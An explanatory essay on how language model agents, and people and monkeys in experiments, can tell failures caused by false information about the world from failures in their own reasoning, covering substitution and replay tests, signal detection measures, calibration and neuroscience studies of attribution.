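# Can language model agents tell errors about the world from errors in their own reasoning?

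## Two kinds of error and the terms for measuring them

A language model produces text. An agent built on one also sends requests to tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the results and uses them to choose its next step. The textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits such an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that calls the model in a loop and runs the tools. When an agent gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the information it had or in how it used that information. Both faults can produce the same wrong answer, but they need different repairs.

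Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the price of a flight with one checked bag. The true fare is 510 and the bag fee is 95, so the right total is 605. In one run the fare tool returns 410, with no error message, and the agent correctly adds 95 and reports 505. In another run the tool returns 510, but the agent drops a hundred while adding, so the traveller again sees 505.

After the bad tool result, the agent should check the fare with a second source, since adding again would only give 505 again. After the bad sum, it should redo the addition, since a second source would only confirm the 510 it already had. An agent that chooses the wrong repair wastes the effort and may become more confident in its wrong total because the check found no error.

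### The substitution test

One way to separate the causes is to correct either the agent's information or its reasoning, leave the other unchanged, and check whether the answer becomes correct. If the total becomes 605 when we substitute the true fare but keep the agent's way of adding, the failure was a world error. The agent held or received false information about its environment, and may have reasoned from it correctly. If the total becomes 605 when we keep the agent's inputs but add them correctly, the failure was a reasoning error, meaning the agent had adequate information but took an invalid step from it.

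Inputs can be right or wrong, and so can the inference, which makes four cells.

| | Valid addition | Invalid addition |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns 510 | 605, right | 505, reasoning error |
| Tool returns 410 | 505, world error | 605, right by accident, if the slip adds a hundred |

In the bottom right cell, the two errors cancel and the agent reports the right total, 605, so correcting only one of them makes the answer wrong. The agent would report 705 if only the tool were corrected, because the slip would still add a hundred to the sum of 510 and 95, and 505 if only the addition were corrected, because it would still be adding 410 and 95. If the slip dropped a hundred instead of adding one, the agent would report 405, and both errors would have to be corrected to get the right total.

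Anyone who grades only final answers will count a run whose errors cancel as a success. It is hard to know how often errors cancel exactly, but a right answer is weak evidence of a sound process. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an earlier study of 150 agent transcripts in which failures to verify were also common in successful runs.

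A false fact can also come from the model itself. Suppose the agent never looks up the bag fee, uses 45 from its training instead, and reports a total of 555. Substituting the true fee corrects the total, so the substitution test alone would classify this as a world error. But the false value didn't come from a tool, so this is a recall error, in which the model relies on its own stored knowledge and that knowledge is false or missing. Because a recall error still concerns a fact about the world, telling it apart from a world error requires finding where the false value entered.

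If an agent remembers a fee of 45 but a tool returns 95, the conflict alone does not show which number is false. According to *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), such conflicts can arise because the tool returns outdated or misleading data, or because the agent passes it the wrong arguments or misreads its output. Of these causes, only outdated or misleading data would be a world error.

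Misreading correct information counts as a reasoning error, even though the agent then works from a false input. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of legal agents, includes a case in which a tool correctly gives a date as 2018 and the agent reads it as 2008. The environment delivered adequate information, and the agent introduced the error when reading it.

Other papers classify errors differently. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) sorts mathematical mistakes into types that include "conceptual" (using the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference), "reasoning" (concluding "if B then A" from "if A then B") and "calculation" (making 3 × 7 equal 22). The last two are both reasoning errors in the sense used here. Using the wrong formula is a recall error if the model lacked the right one, and a reasoning error if it had the right one and misapplied it. *Agent-Diff*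 (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, is closer to the division used here because it separates invented names and identifiers from flaws in the agent's thinking. *DRIVE* (2026), a method for training web agents, counts "invalid assumptions about the environment" as reasoning errors, whereas here an agent misled by a changed rule would have made a world error. Counts of "reasoning errors" from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared without checking how each benchmark defines them.

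### Running the test on a real agent

Making this substitution with a real agent means running the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that goes back to a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue. The software can replace a tool's result, which corresponds to putting in the true fare, or it can redraw the agent's decision from the same model with everything before it unchanged. Because the model may decide differently each time, the software repeats the rerun and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

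Redrawing one decision also redraws every later one, so an early step that had nothing to do with the failure can seem to matter. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which redrawing the decision still makes the run succeed.

Blame is harder to assign when a failure has joint causes. Suppose the tool returns 410 and the agent also skips a routine look at the airline's own page, which would have exposed the mistake. Correcting either fault would make the total right, so testing one step at a time would assign full blame to each. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. In an artificial system built to fail only when two steps both go wrong, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and gave about zero to a third step that played no part in the failure. Shah validated the method only on artificial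 systems of this kind, where the right answer was known in advance.

Reading the transcript takes far fewer resources than a rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that it can't replace one, because a reader can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They also show that a rerun can easily go wrong. They saved snapshots of a test environment whose tools failed at random, restored them, and compared the restored runs with the original, using a fixed script in place of a model. The snapshots were identical in every recorded field, but the restored runs departed from the original in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 states agreed. In the same way,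 a rerun meant to change only the fare could also change which tool calls fail.

Several experiments carry out one half of the test. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) directly tests true inputs with the model's own reasoning. It gave four small models a passage that contained the answer and classified 2,588 questions that they still got wrong. In 61% to 100% of these failures, depending on the model, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Since the passage contained the answer, the fault lay with the models. The earlier *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted cases by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. Large models of that time did well when it was sufficient, but often answered incorrectly instead of declining when it was not. Smaller models often answered incorrectly or declined even when the text was sufficient.

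In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced single steps in failed runs and counted a step as responsible if at least one of three proposed replacements turned failure into success. This repaired 52.4% of failures on school arithmetic problems and 21.9% on hard questions that required web search. They attribute the lower figure to gaps in the search results, which no change to a single step could fill. This explanation fits the distinction between the two kinds of error, but they did not test it separately. On both benchmarks, they also predicted the outcome of each replacement instead of rerunning the agent.

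Pakhomov and Nijkamp's ChainSWE benchmark changes the environment but keeps the agent the same. Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the experimenters reset the code to a clean state, and 36.5% when the agents worked on code as earlier repairs had left it. A mistake made at one step can become part of the environment at the next. The cause of the later failure is then outside the agent's current reasoning, but it is not quite an error about the world, because the damaged code was really there and the agent may have seen it accurately.

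Sometimes rerunning a task cannot identify the cause of an error. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently when feasible, and otherwise keeping the label "multi-cause or unknown".

### The object level and the meta level

Psychologists have an older pair of terms, monitoring and control, for thinking about one's own thinking. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognition into an object level, where the work gets done, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the meta level starting, continuing or stopping a process at the object level.

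*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (Koriat, 2007) illustrates this with a student preparing for an exam. Reading the material, relating it to what the student remembers and filling the gaps by inference all belong to the object level. Noticing that they have not absorbed a chapter would be monitoring, and going back to it would be control.

*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) lists reasoning as an object-level process, along with perception, learning and planning. The object and meta levels therefore don't correspond to the world and reasoning, and the distinction between them is different from the one between world error and reasoning error. In the fare task, reading 410 from the tool and adding 95 to it both happen at the object level. The meta level holds judgements about those steps, such as that 505 is probably right or that the sum needs another look.

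A wrong judgement of one's own correctness is a third kind of error, called a monitoring error. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people were told to study each item, with no time limit, until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They later recalled 49% of the items. Their incomplete memory was an object-level problem, and their belief that it was complete was a monitoring error. A monitoring error can also occur without an object-level error, as when an agent correctly reports 605 but rates the answer as probably wrong.

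In the run with the false fare, the agent's addition is valid but its total is wrong. Asking an agent how confident it is in its answer normally means asking about the total, so its reply does not separate its confidence in its inputs from its confidence in its own steps.

Whether a language model has a meta level in any deeper sense is an open question. Steyvers and Peters (2025) suggest in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that models may not separately assess their own work unless they are designed or prompted to do so. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no settled definition of metacognition for models and noted that many papers use the word for plain reflection and revision. For measurement, it is enough to treat the levels as roles, so a stated confidence counts as monitoring regardless of what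 produces it.

### Detection, attribution and repair

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, without identifying what. Attribution means deciding whether a detected failure came from the world or from the agent's own reasoning, a judgement psychologists have also studied in people. Repair is the action taken after a failure, such as checking a source again or redoing a derivation. Detection and attribution are forms of monitoring, and repair is a form of control. Nelson and Narens treat monitoring and control as logically independent, and they compare monitoring without control to a time traveller who can watch history but may not affect it.

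If the agent compares its 505 with last month's total of 600 for the same trip and notices that something is wrong, it has detected a failure, but the comparison doesn't show whether the error is in the fare or the sum. Even if it then correctly attributes the error to the tool, it may have no other source to check, or it may report 505 anyway. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in changing geographic environments, calls this last behaviour "decision inertia", meaning that an agent keeps an earlier decision despite recognising that a change in the world has invalidated it. A separate category covers agents that miss an update they could have seen. A language model assigned these labels from records of the runs, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection about transcripts applies to them.

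An agent can repair an error without attributing it to a source. If it fetches the fare from a second source and redoes the sum, it will fix either of the two runs without learning whether the fare or the sum was wrong, but it has to do both repairs every time.

Better error detection does not always lead to better answers. Shakarian cites a theorem that, in systems that attach several labels to one item, even a very accurate error detector may not lead to any correction that improves overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that models often contain information that predicts their own failures but do not adapt their behaviour to it. An imprecise detector can still be useful, however. In a system that Shakarian describes for turning word problems into equations, fewer than half of the alarms were correct (a precision of 0.488), but the system reached an accuracy of 0.877 because an alarm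 only had to trigger a second attempt by a stronger model.

*MMErroR* (2026) measures how much a diagnosis helps with repair in models that handle images and text. On 200 sampled problems, showing a model a faulty chain of reasoning barely raised its accuracy. Marking the faulty step helped a little, and naming the type of error helped most. The experimenters supplied the correct diagnosis, so the result doesn't show that the models could have reached it themselves.

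### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Detection and attribution both involve judging which of two kinds of case one is facing. For example, an agent might do 200 runs of the fare task, 100 with a false fare and 100 with a true one, with the option to flag a fare as suspect. Flagging a false fare is a hit, and flagging a true one is a false alarm. If the agent flags 84 of the false fares and 16 of the true ones, its hit rate is 84% and its false alarm rate is 16%.

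Neither rate means much alone. An agent that flags everything has a hit rate of 100% and has told nobody anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, combines the two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of leaning. It assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence, and that the judge raises a flag whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and read "d prime", is the distance between the typical evidence in the two kinds of case, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models act, gives the usual formulas, with H for the hit rate and FA for the false alarm rate:

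d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The agent above therefore has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. A negative c means the agent tends to flag, and a positive c means it tends not to.

| Agent | False fares flagged, of 100 | True fares flagged, of 100 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
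| Even-handed | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 98 | 50 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.58 |

The suspicious agent catches 14 more false fares than the even-handed one, but its ability to tell false from true is almost the same. It catches more only because its threshold for flagging is lower, and it also flags half of the true fares. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns people who check AI-assisted work, warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. It also gives the correction used in the table's last row. Because z is infinite at 100%, the correction adds half a case to the count of flags and one case to the total, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101.

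The hit and false-alarm rates together hint at why an agent's behaviour has changed. According to *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a loss of sensitivity tends to raise false alarms and lower hits, while a shift of criterion moves both in the same direction, as between the first two rows of the table.

No single criterion is right everywhere. If one fare in ten is false, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag a fare only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely under a false fare as under a true one. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to one. An agent that flags readily may thus be well suited to its job, but its readiness to flag should not be counted as skill at telling false fares from true ones.

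The same calculation applies to attribution. Here the 200 cases are 100 world errors and 100 reasoning errors, and we count how often the agent says "the tool was wrong" for each kind. An agent that always blames the tool attributes every world error correctly, but its d' is zero because it blames the tool just as often for reasoning errors.

### Confidence, AUROC and calibration

Many studies ask a model how sure it is of its answer instead of asking it to flag an error, which changes what the model is judging. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call judgements about states of the world type 1 and judgements about one's own correctness type 2. Flagging a false fare is type 1, and confidence in the total is type 2. Fleming and Lau advise against applying the d' formula directly to confidence, because the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width and confidence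 does not fit that assumption.

The usual alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that the area under it requires no assumption about how the evidence is distributed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose an agent gives three correct answers with confidence 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 70% and 60%. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer has higher confidence in four, lower in one and equal in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early chatbot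 model, on multiple-choice questions.

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If it states 75% confidence on each of 40 answers and 30 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 20 are right, it is overconfident by 25 points. Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, averages the size of these gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence.

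An agent can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who gets 60% of questions right and states 90% confidence on every correct answer and 80% on every wrong one. Every correct answer gets higher confidence than any wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, but average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points above the success rate. An agent with the same success rate that states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

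AUROC also changes with task difficulty, even when the judge's insight stays the same. Another measure, meta-d', is meant to correct for this. None of these confidence scores reflects why an answer was wrong. If the agent states 80% confidence in both of its totals of 505, the run with the false fare and the run with the bad sum both count as a wrong answer given with 80% confidence.

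## How people work out whether they or the world caused a failure

Psychologists and neuroscientists study attribution with tasks in which a failure has two possible causes. A participant makes a hard judgement, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, and answers according to a rule that the experimenters sometimes reverse without notice. A wrong answer can come from following a rule that no longer holds, which is a world error, or from misjudging the dots, which resembles a reasoning error such as misreading a correct tool result. Participants learn of each failure from feedback, so these experiments test attribution and repair but not detection.

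### The inference from a failure

Suppose the rule pairs leftward motion with a left button and rightward motion with a right button, and a reversal swaps the buttons. Let h be the chance, before any feedback, that the rule has reversed, and let c be the chance that the participant judged the motion correctly. Negative feedback can then come about in two ways. Either the rule reversed and the judgement was right, which has probability hc, or the rule stayed the same and the judgement was wrong, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − c). A wrong judgement under a reversed rule produces positive feedback, because the two errors cancel, as they did in one cell of the fare table. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a reversal as its share of all failures:

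P(reversal, given a failure) = hc / (hc + (1 − h)(1 − c))

As a hypothetical example, let h be 0.1. If the dots were easy and the participant had a 95% chance of judging them correctly, the formula gives 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68, so the rule has probably changed. If the dots were hard and the chance was 60%, the same feedback gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14, so the participant probably misjudged them.

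The odds of a reversal start at 1 to 9, and each failure multiplies them by c / (1 − c), which is 19 for the easy dots and 1.5 for the hard ones. A single failure on easy dots is enough to raise the probability of a reversal above 50%, but it takes six in a row on hard dots. The second failure on hard dots raises the probability only from 0.14 to 0.20. These figures assume that the rule does not reverse between trials. If it has a 10% chance of doing so each time, the probability after two failures on hard dots is 0.29.

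Someone who is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 95% will blame the rule too often. In 100 trials with a 10% chance of reversal on each, they will fail about 42 times, but only 6 of those failures will be due to a reversal. After each failure they will put the chance of a reversal at 68%, so they will blame the rule all 42 times and be wrong 36 times. Underconfidence produces the opposite mistake. Someone who is right 95% of the time but believes the figure is 60% will fail about 28 times in 200 such trials. They will blame themselves every time, although the rule had reversed in 19 of the 28.

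To attribute failures well, a participant needs confidence that rises and falls with the chance of being right on each trial. If half the trials are easy and half are hard, a participant who always reports 77.5% has the right average confidence. But the formula gives 0.28 after every failure, so the participant never blames the rule for a single failure, even when the dots were easy.

The formula also depends on how a reversal affects the feedback. Both instances of hc become h in tasks where an outdated rule always leads to failure, and h/2 in tasks where it makes the feedback random.

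| Feedback while following the outdated rule | Chance of reversal after one failure, c = 0.95 | Chance of reversal after one failure, c = 0.6 | Failures in a row needed to pass 50%, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if the judgement was wrong | 0.68 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Always negative | 0.69 | 0.22 | 3 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.12 | 10 |

Random feedback makes a change in the world much harder to recognise, because someone following the wrong rule still succeeds half the time.

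### Confidence and the decision to switch

Braden Purcell and Roozbeh Kiani, neuroscientists at New York University, tested in 2016 whether people reason in this way. *In Gauging and Correcting Errors, Brain Plays Confidence Game*, an article in Neuroscience News, describes their experiment. People watched moving dots and reported the overall direction by looking at one of several targets. The correct target for a given direction could change every few trials without a cue. When people were confident about the direction, they took negative feedback as a sign that the correct target had changed and quickly tried a new one. When they were less confident, they counted the failure as partial evidence of a change and stayed with the old target until the evidence from several failures reached a threshold.

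Purcell and Kiani measured this evidence as a log-likelihood ratio, so the evidence from separate failures can be added instead of multiplied. In the illustration above, a failure on easy dots adds log 19, or 2.94, and a failure on hard dots adds log 1.5, or 0.41. With h at 0.1, a reversal becomes more likely than not once the sum passes log 9, or 2.20, which takes one failure on easy dots or six on hard dots.

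The threshold should fall when the world changes more often. With h at 0.3, it drops to 0.85, and three hard failures pass it. According to Neuroscience News, people in the experiment did explore new targets sooner when the environment changed more often.

One difficulty with this evidence is that dots that are easier to judge give people better information as well as more confidence. Harris, Esmaily and colleagues (2024), in *Choice confidence bridges credit assignment to levels of decision hierarchy*, point out that researchers had tested the role of confidence only by varying the sensory evidence. In their own experiment, they used social influence to shift people's confidence instead.

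### Recording and stimulating the brain in monkeys

In *Hierarchical reasoning by neural circuits in the frontal cortex*, Sarafyazd and Jazayeri (2019) gave two macaque monkeys a similar problem. Each monkey saw two flashes separated by 530 to 1,170 milliseconds and had to judge whether the interval was shorter or longer than 850 milliseconds. Under one rule, it had to look towards the second flash after a short interval and away from it after a long one. The other rule reversed these responses. The rules alternated in blocks of 10 trials plus a random number of extra trials, averaging 6.

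Before each interval, the monkey had to report which rule it thought was in force by looking at a blue or a red target. It got a reward only if both the reported rule and the response were correct. The experimenters therefore had a direct record of what the monkey believed about the world, separate from how well it judged the interval.

With that record, the researchers could score each response against both the rule the monkey had reported and the rule actually in force. The monkeys also did a version of the task in which a coloured cue indicated the rule. They followed their own reported rule about as accurately without the cue as with it, but when scored against the true rule, one monkey made 1.76 times as many errors without the cue and the other made 1.62 times as many. The extra errors came from following an outdated rule, not from worse timing. This scoring is much like the substitution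 test, because it holds the animal's judgement fixed and changes only the rule.

The monkeys rarely switched rules after a reward. They switched more often after one error and more often still after two in a row. An error on an easy interval, far from 850 milliseconds, led to more switching than an error on a hard one. Sarafyazd and Jazayeri compared several explanations of this pattern. A model that added up failures, weighted by confidence, fit the behavior, although it needed an extra term for the animals' tendency to persist with a rule longer than an ideal observer would. A model that switched with a fixed probability after each kind of outcome did not fit, nor did one that learned how often the rule changed and timed its switches to match.

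The researchers then recorded from two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain, the dorsomedial frontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Many neurons in both regions responded differently to errors and rewards, and many of those also responded to the trial's difficulty and the number of errors in a row. In the dorsomedial cortex, the signal that distinguished errors from rewards peaked 145 milliseconds after the feedback. The cingulate had a similar signal at 187 milliseconds and a later one, peaking at 415 milliseconds, that predicted whether the monkey would switch rules on the next trial. Activity in the dorsomedial cortex also predicted switches, but more weakly.

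Recordings like these can't show that the cingulate helps to produce the decision, because its activity might only accompany a decision made elsewhere. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the same objection to explaining an agent's failure from its transcript. To test whether the cingulate plays a causal role, Sarafyazd and Jazayeri passed a weak current through it between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the feedback on a random half of error trials. Both monkeys then switched rules more often than on the error trials without stimulation. Because the stimulated trials were chosen at random, the difference shows that activity in this region affects switching.

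The same current affected the monkeys' choices when they had to infer the rule from their failures, but had almost no effect when a cue announced the rule. So stimulation probably didn't just push them to choose the other target. The researchers allow that the monkeys may have made the inference in the cued version too, and that the reliable cue may have overridden it.

In a further experiment, stimulating the dorsomedial cortex shortly after an error changed the firing of cingulate neurons, but only in the version where the monkeys had to infer the rule. The stimulation had no significant effect on behaviour. Together with the timing, the change in firing suggests that the cingulate receives an early signal about the error and uses it in deciding whether to switch.

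Stimulation made the monkeys blame the rule more often but did not improve their attribution. In one monkey, it strengthened the effect of preceding errors. In the other, it increased switching overall, which resembles a shift in criterion.

### Separate signals for the state of the world and readiness to respond

In the monkey experiment, an outdated rule always led to failure. *Beta Oscillations and Pupil-Linked Arousal Regulate the Updating of Cognitive Models* (Marshall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the inference harder with random feedback, as in the last row of the table. The researchers analysed data from 27 of the 36 participants, excluding the rest for frequent eye movements.

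On each trial, participants saw a striped patch on the left and another on the right. A few seconds later both patches reappeared, each turned by up to 12 degrees in either direction or not at all. Participants chose one side and reported which way its patch had turned. On one side, correct reports always earned positive feedback and wrong ones negative feedback. On the other side, the feedback was random. The informative side changed without warning after 5 to 15 trials. The experimenters had explained all this beforehand and let participants practise, so participants knew that negative feedback could mean they had misjudged the rotation or chosen the wrong side. Each of the four response buttons stood for a side and a direction, so a single press recorded both the participant's belief about the world and their perceptual judgement.

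Of the participants' switches between sides, 95.4% came directly after negative feedback. A switch was 2.26 times as likely if the trial before that had also ended in negative feedback. More rotation made the judgement easier, and each extra degree made a switch after a failure 1.11 times as likely. People gave a failure more weight when they had less reason to doubt their own perception, as the formula requires.

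Participants seem to have remembered earlier failures in less detail than the current one. Marshall and colleagues found that the difficulty of the current trial affected switching. They found no significant effect of the difficulty of earlier trials, though they caution that their analysis may have been too insensitive to detect one. People may remember that they failed but forget how sure they had been. An ideal observer would remember both, because a past failure on an easy judgement is still stronger evidence than one on a hard judgement.

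On average, participants completed 7.4 trials between a real change of side and their own switch. That is slow when the sides changed every 5 to 15 trials, but random feedback is weak evidence. To model how belief should develop, the researchers built an ideal observer that applied Bayes' rule on each trial and assumed a one in ten chance that the informative side changed between trials. If p is the current belief that the left side is informative, the belief carried into the next trial is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). This keeps the belief from getting so close to 0 or 1 that later failures can't shift it. The modelled belief in the chosen side began to fall some trials before people switched, but dropped below one half only on the trial just before the switch.

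The researchers measured pupil size and recorded electrical activity from the scalp throughout the task. They focused on the beta rhythm, brain activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second that dips before a movement and rebounds after it. They found changes on two timescales. The slow change followed the evidence about the world. Beta activity fell after negative feedback and stayed lower through the next trial. It fell further with each failure leading up to a switch, then recovered over several trials after the switch. Pupil size changed over the same trials in the opposite direction. Both resembled how the ideal observer's belief changed.

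Fast changes in beta activity and pupil size around each button press tracked how ready people were to respond. Beta activity dipped further before faster responses, and pupils briefly widened more with slow responses. After a switch, beta activity before the movement was lower than usual, but people did not respond any faster. If beta activity reflected only readiness, they should have been faster. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence of two separate components, though scalp recordings can't establish whether these come from different parts of the brain.

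Readiness is also relevant to whether the participant caused the failure. On trials where people misjudged the rotation, they responded more slowly than expected from the task alone, possibly because their attention had lapsed. The brain therefore carries one signal related to whether the world has changed and another related to the person's condition at the time. The experiment did not test whether people use the readiness signal to decide what caused a failure, and the researchers did not manipulate either signal as Sarafyazd and Jazayeri did.

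### Crediting skill and blaming chance

The people and monkeys in these experiments attributed failures fairly sensibly. But *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found a systematic mistake when people judged their own physical skill. Participants played a game resembling whack-a-mole. In the "skill" state, a hit earned positive feedback if it landed close enough to the centre of the mole. In the "random" state, the feedback was random wherever the hit landed. The state changed without notice after about 28 trials on average. After each hit, participants said which state they thought they were in and how confident they were.

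The researchers tested 66 people and excluded 15 who performed at chance or gave nearly the same answer or confidence rating throughout, leaving 51. They set each person's required distance from the centre at the median distance of that person's hits in an earlier session, so that about half of all hits would succeed in either state. In practice, people received positive feedback on 56% of trials in the skill state and 50% in the random state.

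A success alone is therefore weak evidence about the state. From even odds, it raises the probability of the skill state to about 53%, and a failure lowers it to about 47%. Whether the feedback matches the hit is more useful evidence. Negative feedback for a hit near the centre, or positive feedback for a hit near the edge, can happen only in the random state.

Participants nevertheless said "skill" much more often after successes than after failures. After a failure, they were more accurate when the state was random than when it was skill, and after a success the pattern reversed. In signal detection terms, the outcome shifted their criterion, making them readier to answer "random" after a failure and "skill" after a success, regardless of the true state.

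Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model to these choices to find out where the bias came from. On each trial, the model compares the hit with a boundary, written θ, that represents how close to the centre the person thinks a hit must be. It expects positive feedback inside the boundary and negative feedback outside it. A mismatch with the actual feedback counts as an error, e = 1, and a match gives e = 0. The model then updates its evidence z for the random state:

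z(now) = α × e + γ × z(before)

Here α sets how much a mismatch counts, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes older evidence count less. The probability of answering "random" rises with z + β, where β is a constant bias towards one answer. Both α and β can differ between positive and negative feedback.

The fitted boundary was on average almost twice as far from the centre as the real one, which the researchers interpret as an inflated view of ability. In the skill state, a hit that lands outside the real boundary but inside the imagined one earns negative feedback. The person believes the hit was good, so the feedback seems wrong and they attribute the failure to chance. If the same hit earns positive feedback by luck in the random state, the feedback matches their belief and they attribute the success to skill. A single misjudgement of ability can therefore produce both halves of the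 bias. Overconfidence had a similar effect in the earlier calculation, where the participant's inflated c made every failure look like a change in the rule.

In the model, the constant β also favoured "skill" more strongly after positive feedback than after negative feedback. Mismatches counted for more after positive feedback too, but this had the opposite effect, because an undeserved success is evidence for the random state. The researchers suggest that this extra sensitivity to mismatches may partly offset people's inflated view of their ability.

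The researchers compared these causes by removing them from the model one at a time and measuring how much worse it fitted, using AIC, a score on which lower is better. The full model scored 463.9. Giving both kinds of feedback the same α raised the score to 483.3, and giving them the same β raised it to 502.0. Replacing the inflated boundary with the real one raised it to 525.5, so the inflated boundary contributed most. In simulations with the real boundary, the bias disappeared in the random state and shrank in the skill state.

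A large θ could also mean that people knew exactly where their hits landed but misjudged how strict the game was, which would be a false belief about the task rather than about themselves. Okamoto and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it less likely because participants had first practised for 80 trials in which the experimenters told them the true state. The same ambiguity can arise for any agent that misjudges how often it succeeds, since it may be wrong about its own ability or about the standard it has to meet.

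Participants were overconfident when they blamed failures on chance, but not when they credited successes to skill. Their confidence ratings also distinguished right from wrong answers less well after negative feedback in the skill state, where the failure really was their own. There was no significant difference in how well the ratings did this when results were averaged over both states or over both kinds of feedback.

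Participants' behaviour after a failure did not depend entirely on what they blamed for it. Their next hit landed closer to the centre after negative feedback than after positive feedback, even when they had attributed the outcome to chance. Taking more care can correct a bad hit, but it doesn't help when the feedback is random. Okamoto and colleagues note that people adjusting strategically would have taken more care only when they believed their skill mattered.

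### Blaming the body or the object

The problem also arises in movement, where people usually solve it without deliberating. Someone who spills coffee while lifting a cup may have misjudged the cup's weight or their arm's strength. *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task* (Kong, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how people divide what they learn between the object and their own body. Thirty students repeatedly moved a cup of water with the right hand. They then moved an empty cup, which was either the same cup with the left hand, a second identical cup with the right hand, or the second cup with the left hand. People who still expect a full cup lift an empty one too high, so the height of the movement shows how much of the learned weight has carried over.

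When both the hand and the cup changed, 16% of the learning carried over. With the same cup in the other hand, 41% carried over, and with the other cup in the same hand, 74% did. Subtracting the 16% that depended on neither leaves about 24% of the learning tied to the cup and 57% tied to the hand. Weight is a property of the cup, so most of the learning was wrongly tied to the hand, even though participants could see the water being pumped out and knew that the cups were identical. The split probably varies by task. Kong and colleagues note that people learning to move a robot handle that pushes against them seem to attribute much more of the disturbance to the handle.

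Whether an error came from the learner or the world affects what the learner should remember. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* (Berniker and Kording, 2011) describes a computer model of reaching movements that keeps one estimate for the body and another for disturbances in the world. The model always uses the body estimate, but it uses and updates the world estimate only to the extent that a disturbance seems to be present. Otherwise it keeps the world estimate for later, much as a person need not forget the weight of a cup after putting it down. In simulations, the model relearned a disturbance faster the second time, as people do.

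Their model can also detect a disturbance after a person has stopped making errors. If an experimenter rotates the cursor that shows a person's hand position, the person learns to compensate and the errors disappear. To judge whether the rotation is still there, the model compares the observed cursor position with the position predicted from the body estimate alone. These still differ even when the movements are accurate. A model that used only the remaining errors would wrongly infer that the rotation had ended.

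### What carries over to other agents

The formula depends only on probabilities, so it also applies to the agent in the fare task. Let h be the chance that the tool returned a false fare and c the chance that the agent added correctly. If we ignore the rare cases in which two errors cancel, a false fare always produces a wrong total, as in the second row of the table. If h is 0.1 and c is 0.95, an agent that learns its total was wrong should put the chance of a false fare at 0.69 and check the fare first.

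An agent can't tell from its confidence in the total alone whether a false fare or its own addition caused a failure. If its tool is right 90% of the time and its addition is right 95% of the time, it should expect a correct total 85.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95). A second agent with those two rates swapped should expect the same, so both could state the same well-calibrated confidence. After a failure, though, the first agent should recheck the fare first, while the second should put the chance of a false fare at only 0.34 and redo the addition first. To choose between these repairs, an agent needs separate estimates of how reliable its source is and how reliable its own step was.

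Participants in these experiments had advantages that an agent may lack. They knew which causes were possible, received feedback on every trial, and in several cases had practised the task. An agent often has to find out for itself that it failed, and it may not know how often its tools go wrong. The failure may also come from a recall error, a third cause that the two-way formula leaves out.

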